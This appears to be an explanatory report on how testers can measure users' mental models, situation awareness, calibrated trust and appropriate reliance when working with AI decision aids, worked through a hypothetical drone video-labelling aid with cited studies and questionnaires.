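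People also miss patterns in a system's errors. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), users watched videos of blood vessels and judged, with an AI assistant's help, whether the blood was flowing or had stalled. The researchers gave some users an assistant that favoured one answer and so made one kind of error more often. Of 33 such users, 21 thought it made both kinds equally often. Across all users, 72% said they did not know, or were unsure, what types of error the assistant made.

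One reason may be that people treat ability as a single quantity. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. This is a reasonable guess about human colleagues, but it would lead a new analyst who has seen the aid do well over open ground to expect similar results over woodland.

Testers also cannot simply ask users whether they find a system predictable. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire of six statements, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior," and compares 200 participants' answers with how well they predicted the output of a text-sentiment classifier. Participants who felt able to predict the classifier tended to predict it better. But explanations changed how predictable it seemed without changing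 how often participants were right, and when the researchers made its behaviour more random, participants predicted it less well but found it no less predictable. Participants who trusted the classifier more also tended to predict it less accurately.

### Situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. At the first level, the analyst notices trees below the drone. At the second, the analyst understands that the aid's labels now need closer checking, which requires already knowing the aid's limits. At the third, the analyst expects the road to leave the wood in about a minute, when checking can speed up again.

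Endsley also devised the best-known test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While users work in a simulator, testers freeze it at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and ask a few questions about the situation before restarting it. For the video aid, they might ask what terrain the drone is over, which of the last five labels most needs checking and what terrain the drone will reach in a minute. They score each answer against the simulator's record.

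Suppose an analyst does well on the prediction test but, in ten freezes over woodland, answers "woodland" only six times. The analyst knows the aid's limit but four times in ten does not realise that it applies. Another lesson on the aid's weaknesses would not help, but a terrain indicator on the screen might. The Department of Defense recommends checking that users can understand such information during realistic bursts of work, since users may not read an indicator when ten labels arrive together, even if it was clear in a quiet trial.

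The results depend heavily on which questions testers ask. If they ask about the colour of every vehicle, they will mark down an analyst who sensibly ignored colour to watch for weapons. Testers have to work out beforehand what the analyst needs to know at each stage of the task.

Self-rating scales are much easier to administer. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which Richard Taylor developed for aircrew, users rate the demand on their attention, their supply of spare attention and their understanding. The score is understanding − (demand − supply), so ratings of 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 10 for supply give 15 − (12 − 10) = 13. However, people cannot take account of what they missed, so an analyst who never saw a lorry under the trees has no reason to give a lower rating.

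The scales measure perceived awareness, which is still worth knowing because an analyst who rates their own awareness highly but answers few SAGAT questions correctly is unlikely to slow down or ask for help. But the rating cannot replace the test. The Department of Defense wants measures that go beyond self-report, but it advises programmes not to commit to them unless somebody will provide the resources. A freeze test needs a simulator, scripted missions and someone to write and score the questions.

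Critics object that freezing the simulation disturbs what testers want to measure. A pause breaks concentration, the questions hint at what to watch for, and people have to answer from memory. In response, Endsley froze simulated air combat up to three times in a mission and found no measurable effect on how well the pilots fought.

That is a fair answer for air combat, though a trial with a small group of pilots could miss a modest effect. It is less convincing for the video analyst. Pilots in combat are already alert, but a freeze could make an analyst who has spent an hour accepting correct labels more alert, so the test would overstate the analyst's usual awareness. Testers can check this by comparing how many planted errors analysts catch in sessions with and without freezes. They can also ask analysts one question at a time while the work continues and time the answers, which avoids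 the pause but adds to the workload.

### Explanations and what they change

Designers often hope to improve users' understanding of a system by adding explanations of its outputs. Explanation, transparency and traceability are easy to confuse. An explanation gives reasons for a particular output, such as "military, because of the gun barrel". Transparency is openness about the whole system, including how it works, what data the developers used and where it fails. Traceability means that people can later use records of the clip, the model version and its training data to reconstruct how an output was produced. A data sheet that gives the aid's accuracy over woodland provides transparency without explaining any particular label. A complete log may allow investigators to trace an output even if the analyst never sees the log.

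The Department of Defense asks testers to state which definition of explainable AI they are using and to measure how explanations affect users' decisions and the mission. According to its guidebook, no off-the-shelf measure exists. In the basic experiment, one group sees the system's prediction alone and another sees the same prediction with an explanation.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, led by the US Army Research Laboratory. The 320 online participants read short profiles and judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a set amount. All saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

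The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than people who saw the prediction alone. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase across the explanation groups came from cases where the model was wrong, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. The participants were members of the public judging 20 cases each, and experts who had used a system for months might read its explanations more critically.

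Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to find. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about level at 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.66 when they answered alone, 3.61 after they saw the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

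The same researchers got a very different result with written logic questions from the American law school admission test. They divided 80 people into four groups and fixed the AI's accuracy at 60%. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right. Those who saw explanations by human experts got 55.5%, and those who saw explanations by a language model got 72.5%, which was better than the AI alone. The language model's explanations also helped people correct 47.5% of the AI's errors, against 27.5% for people who saw only the answers. The language model was newer than the one in the puzzle study, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

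Still, the type of task probably matters. A reader can check a written argument against a written question, but checking a verbal account of a visual puzzle is almost the same as solving it. Results from other tasks fit this explanation. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people and AI answered questions together, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deception but hardly helped them judge sentiment, where the explanations added little that people could not already see.

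For the video aid, an outline around the supposed gun barrel would give the analyst something to check, while "the shape resembles a military vehicle" would not. Even a checkable explanation may take time away from examining the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI's advice on staff rosters, and found that explanations drew their gaze away from the roster. Participants welcomed the explanations, but they accepted no more of the advice and were no more confident in their decisions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people often did not consider explanations in detail, particularly when the AI agreed with what they already thought.

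The effect of explanations on confidence also varies. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), confidence rose after two styles of explanation but not after a third, which described what would have changed the prediction. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of about 200 people, average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 whether the AI explained its verdict, its uncertainty or nothing.

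The broadest evidence is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on generative AI and found that people gained more from working with AI in experiments where it gave explanations (p = 0.002). But the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and models, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory. Experiments that vary only the explanation are better evidence of its effect. Based on their results, a programme should assume no benefit until it has tested its own explanations on its own users, counting decisions on correct and incorrect outputs separately.

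Showing the system's confidence in each case is a simpler option. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), this helped people match their trust to the system's performance, although the study did not measure mental models directly. The approach depends on confidence being lower when the system is more likely to be wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that one method of extracting confidence from language models scored 0.79 on average at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An analyst shown confidence scores of that quality would still need to know where the system tends to fail.

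### When an update makes the knowledge obsolete

What an analyst learns about a model applies only to the version they learned it from, so retraining can make their predictions less accurate even when the model improves. Retraining the video aid on woodland footage made it better over woodland but worse over open ground. On the 40 test clips, it now fails on three woodland clips and four over open ground, seven in all instead of eight. The analyst still predicts failure on the same ten woodland clips. At best, those include all three woodland failures, so the hit rate falls from 5/8 (62.5%) to 3/7 (43%), and false alarms rise from five to seven.

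Bansal and colleagues also studied this problem in 2019 and proposed measuring compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the new aid keeps 30 of the old aid's 32 successes, its compatibility is 94%. Developers can train for compatibility as well as accuracy, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Compatibility needs the same breakdown by terrain as the other figures, because both lost successes here are over open ground, where the analyst has learned not to look.

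According to earlier research cited in *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021), people correct their mental models when a system surprises them. But they have to notice the unexpected behaviour. An analyst who accepts open-ground labels after a glance will rarely discover that more of them are now wrong. Unless somebody tells the analyst about the errors, the old belief can last for months.

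The Department of Defense recommends that training continue after fielding and follow changes in the system's behaviour. A useful update notice would give this analyst the change in accuracy for each terrain, because the rise in overall accuracy would be misleading on its own. It would also include a few open-ground clips that the old version labelled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Testers can then repeat the prediction test with new clips to see whether the notice worked. Frequent updates leave little time for this training and testing, and the department's 30-day deadline for adopting new models leaves even less. If new versions arrive every month or two, analysts may never use one long enough to learn its weaknesses from experience, and will depend on what the developers tell them.

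## Calibrated trust: what it means and what questionnaires can show

An unannounced update can change the video aid's trustworthiness while the analyst's trust stays the same.

Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on a system when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that belief for a given task under given conditions. Reliance is acting on the system's output, which for the analyst means accepting a label. Each can change while the other two stay the same.

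| Event | Trustworthiness | Trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust on the lens makes the aid less accurate, and the analyst has not noticed | Falls | Same | Same |
| A colleague describes a bad mistake by the aid, but the analyst has no time to check labels anyway | Same | Falls | Same |
| A second drone arrives, and the analyst stops checking labels to keep up | Same | Same | Rises |

Testers would find the dust only by comparing labels with the truth, and would learn of the colleague's story only by asking the analyst. They would see the effect of the second drone in the log of accepted labels.

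### Lee and See's account

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much subsequent research builds on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Lee and See call it an attitude because it includes feeling as well as belief. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and circumstances determine whether the person acts on that intention. Trust guides reliance without fully determining it, because workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can also affect whether the person uses the system.

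They give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust fits a system. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the system's capability. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. To see how these properties differ, suppose four analysts estimate what percentage of the aid's labels are right.

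| | Open ground | Woodland | Usual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's actual accuracy | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Analyst A's estimate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Analyst B's estimate | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| Analyst C's estimate | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Analyst D's estimate | 90% | 60% | 80% |

Analyst A does not distinguish between terrains, so A's trust lacks specificity. Analyst B knows that the aid performs worse in woodland, but B's estimates differ by only three points when the real difference is 30, so resolution is poor. Analyst C estimates the full difference but sets both figures 20 points too low, and will probably reject many good labels. Only Analyst D's trust matches the aid's performance. If testers asked for a single overall figure, they could not tell A, B and D apart.

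An analyst may need to distinguish more than terrain. The aid finds vehicles and then labels them, and an analyst whose trust is specific to each function may believe most of the labels while doubting that the aid has found every vehicle. Trust can also be specific in time, falling as haze drifts across the picture and recovering when it clears. Without that specificity, an analyst adjusts trust only to the aid's long-run average performance.

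Lee and See also group the grounds for trusting a system into performance (its record), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these grounds, but can collapse when it rests on only one. For example, an analyst who knows only that the aid has done well this month may abandon it after two bad errors. An analyst who knows why it fails over trees may instead check those labels more carefully.

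### Why matching rates are not enough

Under the CDAO's 2024 framework on human factors, trust is calibrated when reliance matches performance. The obvious test is to compare the analyst's acceptance rate with the aid's accuracy. The aid is right on 80% of clips, so an analyst who accepts 80% of its labels would seem to have calibrated trust.

But suppose the analyst picks the labels to accept at random. For every 100 clips, the results on average are:

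| | Aid was right | Aid was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst accepts | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Analyst rejects | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Rejecting a label means choosing the other one, so the analyst is right on the 64 correct labels accepted and the four wrong ones rejected, or 68% of clips. Accepting every label would have given 80%, so the analyst has made the aid's results worse even though the acceptance rate exactly matches the aid's accuracy.

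Analysts who accept 80% of the labels can differ widely in how well they judge them. One who rejects exactly the 20 wrong labels gets every clip right, while one who rejects 20 correct labels and accepts all the wrong ones gets only 60% right.

Comparing the rates separately for each terrain is of limited help. If the analyst accepts 90% of labels over open ground and 60% over woodland, but still chooses which ones to accept at random within each terrain, the final decisions are right on 82% of open-ground clips and 52% of woodland clips. Overall, 72% of decisions are right, compared with 80% if the analyst accepted every label.

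The definition wrongly treats trust and reliance as the same kind of quantity. A belief about the aid's accuracy can match that accuracy, as Analyst D's does. Reliance is a series of yes-or-no decisions, and when the aid has an 80% chance of being right, the best response is usually to accept its label every time rather than four times in five. An analyst with D's beliefs who labels woodland better than the aid does should accept every open-ground label and ignore the aid over woodland. Reliance would then be 100% on open ground and zero over woodland. Neither figure matches the aid's accuracy, but this division of work gave about 88% accuracy earlier.

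The CDAO may well have meant something looser, that people should rely on a system only where it performs well. To be testable, the definition must also say that trust should match performance in each condition, and that reliance should depend on whether each output is correct, as far as the user can judge. This reliance is scored in behavioural testing.

How much an analyst should rely on the aid also depends on the harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong label does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the analyst should accept only labels that are more than 80% likely to be right. Two analysts with the same accurate beliefs about the aid could therefore rely on it to very different degrees if one is choosing targets and the other is counting traffic.

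### The twelve-item scale

The most widely used trust questionnaire predates modern machine learning. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues wanted to base its items on data instead of a theory of trust (*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, 1998). Researchers usually cite the version published in 2000.

Jian and colleagues started with 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics judged which words related to trust and suggested others, leaving 96. Another 120 students then rated how strongly each word related to trust or distrust, some thinking of people, some of automated systems and some of trust in general. Words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95, so the researchers treated the two as opposite ends of one scale. Finally, 30 people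 rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of the 30 most relevant words. The researchers used cluster analysis to group the words by similarity, then wrote 12 statements based on the clusters.

Users rate each of the 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". The scorer subtracts each distrust rating from 8, then averages the results with the seven trust ratings. A user who gives every distrust statement a 2 and every trust statement a 5 scores (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) / 12, or about 5.4.

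The main weakness in how the scale was developed is that participants rated words instead of using a machine. *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, found that the original work passed six of 13 checks (46%). The scale's developers did not define trust, report how they turned words into statements, or test the finished scale for reliability (whether its items give consistent results) or validity (whether it measures what it should). *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) also found that the scale skews towards positive ratings, so a 5.4 may reflect less trust than it seems to.

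Some items are poorly suited to testing calibration. Agreeing with "I am familiar with the system" raises the trust score, so an analyst whose rating for that item rises from 1 to 7 over a year gains half a point overall, even if their opinion of the aid has not changed. Agreeing with "I am wary of the system" lowers the score, although analysts should be wary of the aid over woodland. The scale also has no correct score for a system that is right 80% of the time, and an overall score of 7 for such a system would be a warning sign of excessive trust.

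Later work has filled in much of the missing validation. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) is the fullest attempt. In the first two of its four studies, 540 people read short stories about AI applications, including a self-driving car and a virtual assistant that helped choose a phone plan. Some read about a system that performed well or behaved fairly, others about one that did not. Average trust scores differed between the two groups by at least 1.5 standard deviations, a very large effect. Together with other measures, the scores explained over 70% of the variation in people's stated willingness to use the system.

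The same work found two related factors, roughly trust and distrust, where Jian and colleagues had seen a single dimension. The researchers could not rule out that the split comes from the reversed wording of some items. If the split is real, it makes sense for a system that performs unevenly, because an analyst may be both confident in the aid and wary of it. Averaging the two scores would make that analyst look indifferent.

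The researchers also produced a three-item short form covering confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the user can trust it. In two further studies with 362 people, it distinguished good systems from bad ones much as the full scale did. Testers could use it after every block of clips, when the full 12 questions would be too disruptive.

These results are weaker support for testing a system in use. All the participants read descriptions, and they reported both their trust and their intentions about the same story, which tends to make the two agree. People also may not do what they say they are willing to do. Adapting the wording to suit a particular system adds another risk, since *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering a validated questionnaire can easily invalidate it.

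Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment that suggests measuring people's general attitude to machines once is no substitute for repeated questions. People who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See raise the possibility that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the evidence.

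### The Trust of Automated Systems Test

Defence researchers had reasons to want another way to measure trust. According to *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), until recently they could learn about trust only by watching how far people relied on a system. Some operators also disliked questionnaires that attributed motives to simple machines, and gave poor answers as a result.

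The Institute for Defense Analyses therefore developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which has nine items and avoids words such as "deceptive" and "integrity". Four items cover the user's understanding of the system, including whether they know its limits. Five cover the system's performance, including whether it behaves consistently and helps the user reach their goals. Users answer on a seven-point scale, and testers average each group separately. The understanding items roughly correspond to Lee and See's process, and the performance items to their performance, while purpose has no items of its own.

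Keeping the two averages separate is useful. An analyst who gives performance a 6 and understanding a 2 trusts the aid without knowing why, and may be slow to notice when it enters woodland. An analyst who gives performance a 3 and understanding a 6 may have good reasons to doubt the aid.

In samples of military-affiliated people and civilians, the developers found the same two factors, and the scores predicted answers on related questionnaires. This supports the claim that TOAST measures trust consistently, but doesn't show that the trust is deserved. The understanding items record how well people think they understand a system, and Schuff and colleagues found that this can differ from how well they predict its behaviour. An analyst who rates their knowledge of the system's limits at 6 should therefore still take the prediction test.

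Neither TOAST nor the twelve-item scale appears to have been validated with people using a language model for real tasks. Both are hard to apply to a chatbot because its reliability varies so much with the question. A user might trust it to tidy up an email but not to give the dose of a drug, and "the system" in a questionnaire covers both tasks.

The Army has begun to collect trust data in more realistic settings. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, describes measurements from over 80 soldiers in tabletop exercises, force-on-force exercises and simulations. This work is part of a Pentagon effort, begun in 2023, to establish methods for measuring calibrated trust. In such a trial, testers could give soldiers the same questionnaire after an hour using the video aid over open ground and again after an hour over woodland. If the average score falls only from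 5.6 to 5.5, trust is barely following the aid's accuracy. A fall from 5.6 to 3.8 would show that trust is at least moving in the right direction. But testers still could not tell whether trust had fallen too far, because no conversion exists between a score of 3.8 and an accuracy of 60%.

### Asking for a percentage

Testers can avoid the conversion by asking for percentages, as in the prediction test, because the answers are then in the same units as accuracy. They can score the answers in two ways.

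Calibration error measures how far a user's confidence in an aid's outputs is from the aid's accuracy. The outputs are grouped by the user's stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Suppose an analyst gives 90% confidence to 60 labels and 60% to another 40, and the aid is right on 80% of each group. The gaps are 10 and 20 points, so the calibration error is 14 points, even though the analyst's average confidence of 78% is close to the aid's 80% accuracy.

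Discrimination measures how well the user can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Testers pair every right output with every wrong one and calculate the share of these pairs in which the user had more confidence in the right output, counting ties as half. This share is the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This analyst scores 0.5 because the labels they were more confident in were correct no more often than the others.

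Steyvers and colleagues used both measures to compare language models' confidence in their own answers with people's confidence in those answers. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o on trivia, and measured each model's confidence from its internal probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers that came with the model's ordinary explanations.

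| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but hardly any of that information reached the reader. People's calibration error was much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions most of people's error came from overconfidence.

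In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed these phrases closely. When the researchers then kept only the answers where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. This analysis simulates honest wording using existing answers, so a trial in which every participant gets suitably worded explanations would be stronger evidence.

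Better-matched trust did not lead to better decisions. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and the suitable phrases did not make those answers more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Decisions might improve with the video aid, because rejecting a wrong label leaves only the right one.

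The overconfidence in this study may not carry over to ordinary use. The researchers chose questions to cover the range of model confidence evenly, so hard questions were probably more common than usual, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. A participant whose expectations came from everyday use would look overconfident on these questions. The choice of questions affects calibration more than discrimination, so the discrimination gap is harder to explain this way. All three models are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

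Even if people made full use of a model's confidence scores, their trust could distinguish right answers from wrong ones only as well as the scores do. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* describes a model with well-calibrated confidence that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. An analyst who used similar scores to filter the aid's labels would also have to choose between accepting more errors and discarding correct labels.

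### Whether "trust" is the right word

Some critics would drop the concept of trust altogether. Trust between people often involves expectations about motives. Lee and See quote a definition from the sociologist Bernard Barber in which we expect others to put our interests above their own. The video aid has no interests or obligations. These critics argue that asking analysts whether the aid has integrity encourages them to think of it as a colleague, and that testers would do better to record reliance, which they can observe and which determines the outcome.

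The objection is strong against particular items, and the developers of TOAST accepted much of it. It is weaker against the concept of trust, because Lee and See's definition requires only an expectation of help under uncertainty. Measuring reliance alone also doesn't show why people rely on an aid. Suppose two analysts each accept 95 labels out of 100, one because she believes the aid is nearly always right and the other because he has no time to check. Their logs of accepted labels would be the same, but if their commander halved the workload, the second analyst would probably start checking and the first might not. A colleague to share the work would have helped him, but she needs to learn how the aid performs in woodland.

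For a narrow tool like the video aid, testers could measure trust without using the word, by asking users how many of the next 100 labels over woodland will be right. That question would leave out too much for a consumer chatbot whose maker earns more when people use it longer. A user might expect the chatbot's answers to be accurate but doubt that the company designed it to serve them, and an estimate of accuracy would not reveal that doubt.

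## Measuring whether people rely on the system when they should

A log of accepted labels shows how often the analyst accepted the aid's advice, but not whether the advice changed the analyst's decisions. An analyst who would have called a lorry military anyway isn't relying on the aid by accepting that label. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the user's own answer and the advice agree. Testers therefore need to know what the analyst would have decided without the aid.

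Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for measuring how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often, but their ratings explained only 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

### Answer, advice, answer again

In the standard test, the user answers alone, sees the system's advice, and then keeps or changes their answer. The design comes from research on how people use human advisers. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this design.

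In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) derived two scores from this design: relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Plainer names for these are the switching score and the holding score, respectively.

- Switching score: of the cases where the user was wrong at first and the system was right, the share in which the user switches to the right answer.
- Holding score: of the cases where the user was right at first and the system was wrong, the share in which the user keeps the right answer.

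The switching and holding scores both run from 0 to 1. A low switching score means under-reliance, and a low holding score means over-reliance. Suppose an analyst labels 200 clips alone, then sees the aid's labels and changes an answer only when the aid disagrees.

| First answers | Clips | What the analyst does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 110 | Keeps the answer | 110 |
| Only the aid right | 50 | Switches in 40 | 40 |
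| Only the analyst right | 30 | Holds in 12 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 162 |

The switching score is 40/50, or 0.80, and the holding score is 12/30, or 0.40. The analyst usually accepts the aid's corrections but also gives up most of the correct answers that the aid disputes. Final accuracy is 162/200, or 81%. The analyst alone would have scored 70% and the aid alone 80%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 95%, missing only the ten clips that both got wrong.

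Ten of the 22 experiments use an older method that leaves out the first answer. By that method, the analyst would score 94% for accepting 150 of the aid's 160 correct labels. That looks better than a switching score of 0.80 because the analyst had already chosen the same label in 110 of those 150 cases.

People with the same final accuracy can differ greatly in how they rely on the aid. A second analyst who switches in all 50 cases and holds in only two of the 30 also finishes with 162 right answers. This analyst almost always follows the aid, so their accuracy would fall sharply if the aid got worse. The first analyst has at least some ability to resist the aid.

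Each score is calculated from only some of the clips. If 200 clips give an analyst 30 chances to hold, a holding score of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.58, so a single analyst's score is a rough estimate.

### Following too often, or at the wrong times

Advising this analyst to be more sceptical could make their results worse, even though a holding score of 0.40 seems to call for it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, arguing that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up how often people follow the system with how well they choose when to follow it.

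The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the system. The analyst and the aid disagree on 80 clips, and the analyst follows the aid on 58 of them (40 rightly and 18 wrongly), or 72.5%. Someone who always chose correctly would follow it on 50, or 62.5%, so the analyst over-relies on the aid.

To find what this costs, imagine someone who also follows the aid 58 times but chooses the best possible occasions. This person follows it on all 50 clips where it is right and has to follow it on eight where it is wrong. That leaves 182 right answers, or 91%. The loss therefore has two parts:

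- Reliance loss, from following the aid too often: 95% − 91% = 4 points.
- Discrimination loss, from following it at the wrong times: 91% − 81% = 10 points.

Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the amount a perfect chooser would gain over the better of the two working alone, here 95% − 80% = 15 percentage points. The losses become 0.27 and 0.67.

Suppose a trainer tells the analyst to be more sceptical, and the analyst follows the aid eight fewer times without getting any better at choosing when to follow it. On average, the analyst loses 5.5 correct labels and avoids 2.5 wrong ones. Accuracy falls to about 79.5%, even though the analyst now follows the aid as often as the perfect chooser does. Training on which labels to doubt would have been more useful.

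The two methods disagree most when nothing about a clip reveals whether the aid has failed. In that case the analyst should follow the aid every time, since it is right in 50 of the 80 disagreements. The holding score would then be zero, which looks like blind obedience, but no one could have done better with the information available. Schemmer and colleagues accept this point and intend their scores for systems whose errors have a pattern that people can recognise.

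The decision-theoretic method also has a weakness, because its result depends on what the ideal chooser is assumed to know. The 95% figure assumes a chooser who knows in hindsight which answer was right. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper limit, and calculate a lower one by sorting the cases into groups and finding the best choice for each group. Suppose terrain is the only useful clue, and the aid is right in 40 of 53 disagreements over open ground and 10 of 27 over woodland. The best rule is then to follow the aid over open ground and keep the analyst's own answer over woodland, which gives 167 right answers, or 83.5%. The analyst's 81% is only 2.5 points below this limit, compared with 14 points below the upper one. A programme that paid for training in the hope of recovering all 14 points would probably be disappointed, so testers should report both limits.

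The distinction has changed the interpretation of at least one published experiment. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

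### What explanations do to the two scores

The earlier evidence on explanations was mostly about accuracy and confidence. Evaluators can use the two scores to tell whether an explanation helps people choose between their own answer and the system's, or only makes them more willing to follow the system.

Schemmer and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the model's verdict, and half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. The highlighting raised the switching score from 0.30 to 0.39 (p = 0.05), while the holding score barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.69 (p = 0.54). A designer would want this pattern, but the first result is only just significant, and the study could have missed a small fall in holding.

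Other experiments found a trade-off between the two scores. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher switching score but a lower holding score than explanations that listed features. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports an image-classification test with 126 people in which explanations shown with confidence scores raised the holding score and lowered the switching score. When one score rises and the other falls, people have most likely become more or less willing to follow the system in general, and whether that helps depends on how often the system is right.

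This is a particular worry with language models because their text is fluent. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier work found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their reasoning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. Cohen and colleagues' written logic questions, where people could check the explanations, remain a counterexample.

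### Automation bias in military tasks

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a system that performs better than one's own judgement. Both have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile's automated identification, and a habit of deferring to its automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

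Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In most test rounds, after giving an answer, they received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser either as thoroughly tested or as still in testing.

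Horowitz and Kahn scored people's background in AI with an index of their knowledge, familiarity and experience. In the main finding, people with the least background changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time after advice from an AI. The rate peaked at 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

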